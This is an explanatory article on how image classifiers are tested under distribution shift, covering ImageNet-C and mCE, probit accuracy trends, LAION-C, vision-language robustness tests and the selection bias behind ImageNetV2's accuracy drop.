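# How well image classifiers keep their accuracy on shifted data: benchmarks, linear trends and agreement-on-the-line

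## What does it mean to test a classifier on shifted data?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "strawberry" or "lighthouse", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers fit those numbers to a training set, a large collection of labeled pictures, and then measure the classifier's accuracy on a test set, a second collection kept out of training. A classifier that does well on test pictures from the same source as its training pictures usually does worse when the pictures change, for example when they come from another camera or country, show fog, or are drawings instead of photographs. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. They want to know how much accuracy a classifier loses under one, and whether anybody can predict the loss.

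The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the classifier's highest-ranked label is correct. Top-1 error is the remaining share. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the five highest-ranked.

The standard dataset for this work is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that has stayed the same since 2012. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The team entered each class name into search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. Because the organisers keep the test labels secret, most researchers report accuracy on the validation images, and this is nearly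 always what "ImageNet accuracy" means.

ImageNet accuracy is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), but some of the labels used to compute it are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five errors. Volkov and colleagues rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. They also found that a third of the images fit more than one label, and that 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The newer count covers far more images and is probably the better guide. Test sets derived from ImageNet inherit these faults.

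### What a test score guarantees

The case for trusting a test score is statistical. Suppose that some source D supplies pictures x with correct labels y, and write f(x) for the label that classifier f gives to x. The quantity of interest is the accuracy over everything that D could supply:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x)=y]$$

We can't compute a classifier's accuracy on D directly, but we can estimate it closely from a random sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most one percentage point either way. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it is about half that.

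The argument assumes that the test pictures come from D and that the developers did not tune the classifier to those particular pictures. Recht and colleagues make both assumptions visible by splitting the difference between a model's error on an old test set S and its error on a new test set S′, drawn from a source D′:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L stands for the error rate. L_S − L_D is the adaptivity gap, which tuning to S widens. L_D − L_D′ is the distribution gap, the systematic effect of changing the source. L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error. A larger test set from D reduces the uncertainty about acc_D but not about the distribution gap. That is why Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call the guarantee from an ordinary test narrow, since it covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution.

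Theory does supply a bound for other distributions:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

Here d is a distance between the two sources, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The bound is true but too loose to be much use. If d is 0.3, a classifier with 80% accuracy on D could have anywhere from 50% to 100% accuracy on D′. For real photographs, researchers also lack a precise description of either source, so they cannot calculate d and have to measure accuracy on D′ instead.

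In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, such as the ImageNet validation set, from the same source as the task's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on data with the same classes but from a different source or under altered conditions.

Strictly, whether a test picture is "out of distribution" (OOD) depends on which pictures the model was trained on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the huge image collections scraped from the web contain plenty of blur and compression damage. A blurry test picture may therefore be OOD for a network trained only on ImageNet but familiar to one trained on web images. By convention, though, "in-distribution" (ID) and "OOD" are still defined relative to the task's own dataset, so ImageNet validation accuracy counts as ID accuracy for both networks.

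### Synthetic and natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) sorts shifts by whether anyone has altered the images. In a synthetic shift, researchers modify existing test images. For example, the ImageNet-C benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet validation photographs, including random pixel noise. A natural shift uses unmodified images that differ in how, where or when people collected them. In the iWildCam dataset, which Miller and colleagues use, the task is to name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera in the wild. The OOD photographs come from cameras that weren't used for the training set, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

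Synthetic shifts are easy to control. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, can adjust its strength, and can keep the original label. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier sees in use, but several things tend to change at once. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) complain that existing datasets vary time, camera and location together and in unspecified ways, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop in accuracy.

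New pictures also need new labels, and a drop in accuracy shows a weakness in the classifier only if those labels are correct. Taori and colleagues therefore focus on natural test sets that people have thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap between its accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data.

### OOD detection is a different problem

All of these tests keep the list of classes fixed, so every picture has a correct answer that the model can give. Researchers on OOD detection mostly study pictures that belong to none of the classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. Any label it returns will be wrong, so it should reject the picture. Researchers call the appearance of new classes semantic shift. They call it covariate shift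 when the classes stay the same and only the look of the pictures changes.

Detection is also measured differently. A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. A network that has learned to classify does not necessarily detect foreign inputs well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard detection method to pick out dogs. The training task had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and the AUROC was 0.537.

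Robustness research and OOD detection research use the same terms differently. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on a detection method, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier ought to handle them. A noisy photograph of a cat is therefore ID in that paper, though it would be OOD in a robustness benchmark.

Not everyone accepts that a classifier should label every covariate-shifted picture. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) contains the objection that some alterations leave the task ill-posed even though the classes have not changed, and that the classifier should then flag the input. This is hard to dispute for the most extreme alterations. Li, Klein and colleagues tuned the strongest level of each of their distortions until either people or a modern vision model could do no better than chance. A wrong label is not much of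 a failure on a picture that people cannot recognise either. Accuracy benchmarks cannot reward a classifier for abstaining, so their hardest images are best read as marking the limit of what to expect from a classifier.

### Matching the label sets

Many shifted test sets cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on all 1,000 is misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, from 200 of the classes. They chose not to include more, partly because annotators would have had to tell Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers in drawings. Leaving out such look-alikes also makes the task easier for a network.

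ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, has a top-1 error of 63.9% on the renditions in ImageNet-R. On ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes, its error is 7.9%, so the change from photographs to renditions raises the error by 56 percentage points. Comparing ImageNet-R with the full ImageNet validation set, where the error is 23.9%, gives an increase of only 40 points and understates the effect of the change by more than a quarter.

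By contrast, comparing accuracy on all of ImageNet with accuracy on ObjectNet, a test set of objects in varied scenes, slightly overstates the loss. ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet, and those are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. For ObjectNet and several other test sets, Taori and colleagues compute the ID score using only ImageNet test images from the classes shared with the shifted data.

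Both scores should also use the same list of labels, because a classifier limited to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels cannot wrongly choose one of the other 800. The same applies when labels are merged into broader categories. The LAION-C benchmark merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 groups such as "bird" and "boat", and Li, Klein and colleagues built a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 groups before comparing the two.

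### Two meanings of "clean"

Hendrycks and Dietterich call the original images "clean", before they add noise or fog, and LAION-C uses "clean accuracy" in the same way. Researchers who study deliberate attacks use "clean" for pictures that an attacker has not altered. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, they normally report both clean accuracy on unperturbed test data and accuracy under a standard attack. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack-resistant network called Swin-L with a clean accuracy of 79.7% and an accuracy of 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

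Both groups mean the same number by "clean accuracy" when the unattacked pictures are plain ImageNet photographs. They disagree about whether accuracy on a photograph with artificial fog and no attacker counts as clean. Here, clean accuracy means accuracy on inputs that nobody has tailored to the model. These inputs can be ID or OOD, and they include foggy or noisy pictures. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy when someone alters each input, within a small limit, to make the tested model fail.

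### Scatter plots, R² and the probit transform

Testing one model on two datasets gives a single drop in accuracy, which isn't enough to establish a pattern, so Miller and colleagues test many models. They train them on data from D, varying the design, the amount of data and the training procedure, and score each model on a test set from D and another from D′. They plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. A model on the diagonal y = x is equally accurate on both test sets, and the vertical distance from a point below the diagonal up to it is that model's drop in accuracy.

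If the points seem to follow a straight line, R² measures how closely they do so:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y_i is the OOD accuracy of model i, ŷ_i is the value that the line predicts for it, and ȳ is the average over all models. R² is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the average. R² can be high even when models lose a lot of accuracy. If every model lost exactly 30 percentage points, R² would be 1. R² also depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose the points scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of one percentage point. R² is then about 0.99 if the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, but only 0.8 if that standard deviation is two points.

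A straight line fitted to raw accuracies can predict impossible values, because accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues fitted such a line to accuracies on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and on a new test set that imitates it. The predicted new accuracy was 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points. The line worked well for their models, which scored between 83% and 98% on the original images, but it would predict an accuracy of -5% for a model that scored 40%.

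The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, maps accuracies strictly between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. It is the inverse of Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 95% becomes about 1.64. On this scale, the step from 80% to 95% is nearly as long as the step from 50% to 80%, which fits the intuition that the last errors are the hardest to remove.

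A straight line on this scale has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + b$$

and looks curved in raw percentages. With the invented values a = 1 and b = −0.5, the three accuracies come out as follows.

| ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | After subtracting 0.5 | OOD accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% | 19 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% | 17 |
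| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% | 8 |

On the probit scale, accuracy falls by the same amount for all three models, but the best model loses less than half as many percentage points as the others. A smaller drop in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that better models handle the shift in a new way.

Miller and colleagues report that their trends are substantially more precise on this scale than in raw percentages. Taori and colleagues use the similar logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy p, which Miller and colleagues find works about as well. The axes of such plots often still show ordinary percentages, so their uneven spacing is the only visible sign of the transform. R² values from different scales are not strictly comparable.

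## How is accuracy under noise, blur and bad weather measured?

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the standard collection of synthetic shifts. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Gaussian noise, for example, imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light, and impulse noise imitates the stray pixels caused by bit errors. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs has 75 corrupted versions, and ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million images. Where possible, the programs add randomness so no two images have the same fog.

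Researchers may train a network on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train it on the 15 corruptions, and they should say so if they do. This is because the benchmark is supposed to show how well a network classifies images with corruptions it was not trained on. They may use cropping, mirroring and other distortions outside the 15. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some later papers average results over all 19.

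CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. It takes much less compute to run because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, but it is a doubtful substitute for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), that results on such small images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

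### Corruption error and mCE

Write E for a top-1 error rate, f for the classifier, c for the corruption and s for the severity. The corruption error (CE) compares the classifier with AlexNet, a much older network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides objects more often than a change of brightness does. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average.

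A low mCE rewards a classifier for being right on damaged pictures, whatever the reason. A network that is simply better at recognizing objects will get a lower mCE even if damage costs it as much as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure, which subtracts the error on undamaged images at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

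"Clean" here means the original ImageNet images. (The original formula omits the inner brackets, which *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) supplies.) The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. A classifier can score well on it by losing little accuracy under corruption, even if it was inaccurate to begin with. A program that guessed at random would lose no accuracy and score a perfect 0, although its mCE would be about 129.

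These are the published figures for ResNet-50:

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
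| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |
| **Average** | **78.9** | **76.7** | **105.0** |

ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet by mCE. It makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness, 89% as many under frosted-glass blur, and about 77% as many on average. But its relative mCE is slightly worse than AlexNet's, because its error rate rises slightly more when images are corrupted. AlexNet's error rises 35 points, from 43.5% on the original images to 78.9% on the corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's rises 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 leads by almost 20 points on the original images and by 18 on the corrupted ones, so nearly all of its advantage on corrupted images was already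 present on the originals. The two models' drops in accuracy are also nearly equal on the probit scale, at about 0.97 for AlexNet and 0.99 for ResNet-50.

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, but in their results some design changes helped by more than the gain in ordinary accuracy would suggest. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet with more parallel pathways, has an error of 22.9% on the original images, only one point better than ResNet-50, yet its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 scores 62.2 and 80.1.

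The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that change gradually, for example by sliding the image sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighboring frame pairs on which the top answer changes (for noise, each frame is compared with the original image instead). Dividing it by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging that over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer on 15.6% of neighboring frame pairs when the object was gradually rescaled. The flip rate doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong answer scores well. The ranking can also differ from ImageNet-C's: VGG-19, an older network,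 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

### Does AlexNet belong in the formula?

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruptions unequal weights. One extra percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the CE for brightness but only 1.1 to the CE for impulse noise, because AlexNet made many more errors on impulse noise. The weights are not based on how often each corruption occurs in practice.

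*Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) raises a different objection, that a fixed-depth network is a poor baseline for networks whose depth adapts as they run. This seems less serious, because AlexNet's errors are the same 15 constants for every classifier compared and can change a ranking only through the weight they give each corruption.

Papers now use "mCE" for different quantities. Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, and later papers chose different ones. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline error of 100%, which makes mCE a plain average error over 19 corruptions. *PDE+* (2023) uses ResNet-18 as the baseline on CIFAR-10-C. With a 100% baseline and the original 15 corruptions, the same ResNet-50 would have an mCE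 of about 61 instead of 76.7. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting the plain average error alongside the AlexNet version.

### Compressed files and hidden objects

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. People can hardly see this damage, but it can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tests InceptionV3, another standard network, after training it on noisy pictures. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when the researchers added the noise in memory, without saving the pictures as JPEGs, but 10% accurate on the released files.

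Across all five severities of Gaussian noise, training on noise raised accuracy by 27 points (from 40.3% to 67.5%) when the noise was added in memory, but by only 4 points (from 36.6% to 40.3%) on the compressed image files. The network had apparently learned to handle the exact kind of noise it trained on, but not the same noise after compression. Taori and colleagues later tested most of their corruptions both in memory and from files. Scores from the two methods should not be put in the same table, particularly for networks trained on noise.

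*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object. Standard mCE gives that level the same weight as the other four, so part of a classifier's error may come from images that nobody could label.

Some of the 15 corruptions test overlapping kinds of robustness. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to one kind of noise goes with robustness to others, and that training on camera shake helps with defocus blur. A method that handles fine-grained noise therefore gets credit three times, once for each type of noise in the benchmark. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted corruptions by this kind of overlap in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They used the categories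 to build sets of corruptions that predict robustness to natural corruptions better than existing benchmarks do.

### Training on look-alikes

Many methods that lower mCE rely on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Researchers who follow the ImageNet-C rule remove any alteration that is also a test corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that the remaining alterations can still resemble the test corruptions. In one small experiment, they shifted or otherwise moved copies of pictures, overlaid them and trained networks on the results. No training picture had motion blur, but overlaid shifted copies look much like it, and these networks did far better on motion blur than a network trained on unaltered pictures. Altering the colors brought no such gain.

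To measure the resemblance, they describe each alteration t by a list of numbers f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

where A is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces and the second term is the average over random versions of the corruption. They take the minimum, not the average, because a network can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6.

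If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that are less like the old ones. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They picked the ten least similar to ImageNet-C from 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was about equally accurate on both sets.

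| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over standard training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, loses nearly all of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several copies of a picture altered in simple ways, keeps more than half, although the two methods had performed equally well on ImageNet-C. DeepAugment passes pictures through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. Combining it with AugMix also preserves more than half of the gain.

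Five other networks, which do not depend mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent change between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, and three of them did better on ImageNet-C-bar, so it is unlikely that the new set is simply harder. Resemblance between the augmentations and the corruptions does not fully explain the results, though, because training on pictures repainted in artistic styles also lost part of its benefit, and those pictures look like none of the corruptions. The results also depend heavily on which ten corruptions were chosen. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as standard training.

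Mintun and colleagues suggest developing a method on one set of corruptions and holding back a dissimilar set for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C would not suit this split because they resemble the other 15.

### Artificial and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether the blur in ImageNet-C is related to the blur in real photographs. They used Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They found the photographs by searching the photo site Flickr for a class name and the word "blurry".

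| Network | Mean error on ImageNet-C blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with pretraining on ten times more data | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| with training against attacks | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58 | 54.3 |

Every change that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur, and training against deliberate attacks reduced accuracy on both. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as support for using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for real corruptions. That seems fair for the direction of an effect, but the sizes differ a lot. DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. Pretraining on more data gives a smaller gain on artificial blur, and about two thirds of it carries over to real blur.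 AugMix alone beats extra pretraining by 5 points on artificial blur. On real blur the two differ by less than a point, which means little with only 1,000 photographs.

This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding, from tests on their new corruptions, that some of the benefit of augmentation is general and some is specific to the test. Blur is also only one kind of corruption, and Taori and colleagues dispute that gains on ImageNet-C generally carry over to natural shifts.

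### LAION-C

Web images used for training probably already include ImageNet-C's corruptions, so Li, Klein and colleagues designed LAION-C around six distortions that should be rare even in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The benchmark has 273 images for each of 16 broad classes. Each image appears with every distortion at five strengths, for a total of about 131,000 distorted images. The scores below are averages over the five strengths, and random guessing would score about 6%.

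| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Best person (%) | Best listed model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | small pictures of similar color replace its tiles | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | blocks and color channels slide sideways | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | short colored strokes redraw it | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | squares become lighter or darker | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | hundreds of shapes cover it | 40.4 | 81.0 |
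| Stickers | patches of other photographs cover it | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The human scores come from 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a class. The best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. The best single model, EVA, a large network trained on web images, averaged 67.5%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely on LAION-C. Two that scored 87.6% and 88.3% on ImageNet scored 42.3% and 57.8% on LAION-C.

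Li, Klein and colleagues offer the low scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is less familiar to these models, but a distortion could also lower scores by destroying the picture. Two other checks are more useful. A standard measure of the distance between image collections put LAION-C at about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C at about 40. The researchers also trained one model on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the pictures still contain enough information to identify the object, though the strongest mosaics and stickers may not.

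The models' lead over people is largest when something covers the object or the lighting changes. At the highest strength, the stickers covering the object hide about 92% of it. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models then use scraps of background. That is a legitimate way to get the answer, but it isn't evidence that the models recognize the object. People and models also tend to fail on different pictures.

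### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so a corruption test for them can cover more than naming objects. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 alterations to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. It uses 42 of them at three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, without strength levels, for 133 conditions in total. The main comparison covers nine models with downloadable weights.

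On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, how severe the damage looked to a person poorly predicted how much it reduced accuracy. Mild glass blur lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than strong glass blur. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing the picture or stretching it elastically. Saxena and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that such changes disturb the small patches into which these models divide a picture, whereas noise and compression leave the layout intact.

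Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered accuracy by 6.9. Some of this drop may not reflect a weakness in the models, since mirroring can change the right answer to a question about left and right. ImageNet-C avoids this problem because mirroring or blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE, but they replace AlexNet as the baseline with the model that does worst on the original images. On MMBench, that baseline is Gemma-3-12B, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, has an mCE of 62.9. This score is not comparable to an mCE of 62.9 on ImageNet-C.

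A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by how much the picture contributes to accuracy. By that measure, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with damaged pictures than with intact ones. The difference averages about half a percentage point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions, and is probably due to chance.

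## What do test sets of newly collected images measure?

To build a natural-shift test set, somebody has to choose the photographs as well as label them. When accuracy drops on such a set, the classifier may be at fault, but the labels may also be wrong or the pictures unusually hard. Most disputes over these test sets are about telling the causes apart. Four of the best-known sets for ImageNet classifiers are:

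| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, gathered in the same way |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 (of its 313) | Random room, rotation and camera angle |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Only pictures that one particular network got wrong |

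### ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether almost a decade of tuning on the same validation images had inflated ImageNet scores, so they repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's, then showed these pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and the name of one class, and selected the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

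The grids also contained some original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate ImageNet's own selection frequencies. For each class, they drew ten new images with a matching spread of frequencies. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. Finally, they reviewed the new images by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

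Every model was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Tuning to the old images is unlikely to have caused the accuracy drop, because each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have shown the smallest gains on the new images. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score equally, which this comparison would not detect.

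They suspected the choice of pictures instead, and built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool to check.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to ImageNet's | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most-selected pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The name "ImageNetV2" usually means the first of these. All three have hand-checked labels and come from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That gap is about as large as the full accuracy range among the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so it was puzzling that the matched set was harder than ImageNet.

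### The selection bias in ImageNetV2

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps the few that land heads every time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones so far, but more flips would show that they are fair.

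A selection rate measured from only ten workers is noisy, like the share of heads in ten coin flips. The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, whereas ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter. A Flickr picture that 75% of the workers selected was therefore probably a somewhat worse picture whose rate was too high by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same rate was more likely to be better than its rate indicated. Matching the two sources by measured selection rate thus produces a new test set that is harder than the old one.

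Engstrom and colleagues work this out exactly for a simplified case. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency, the share that an unlimited number of workers would give. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans toward higher values, in ImageNet. With n workers per picture, the matched set has the distribution

$$p_{V2}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}(s)$$

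For n = 10 and α = β = 2, about 29% of the matched set looks like the unfiltered Flickr pool. Hiring more workers shrinks that share but never brings it to zero.

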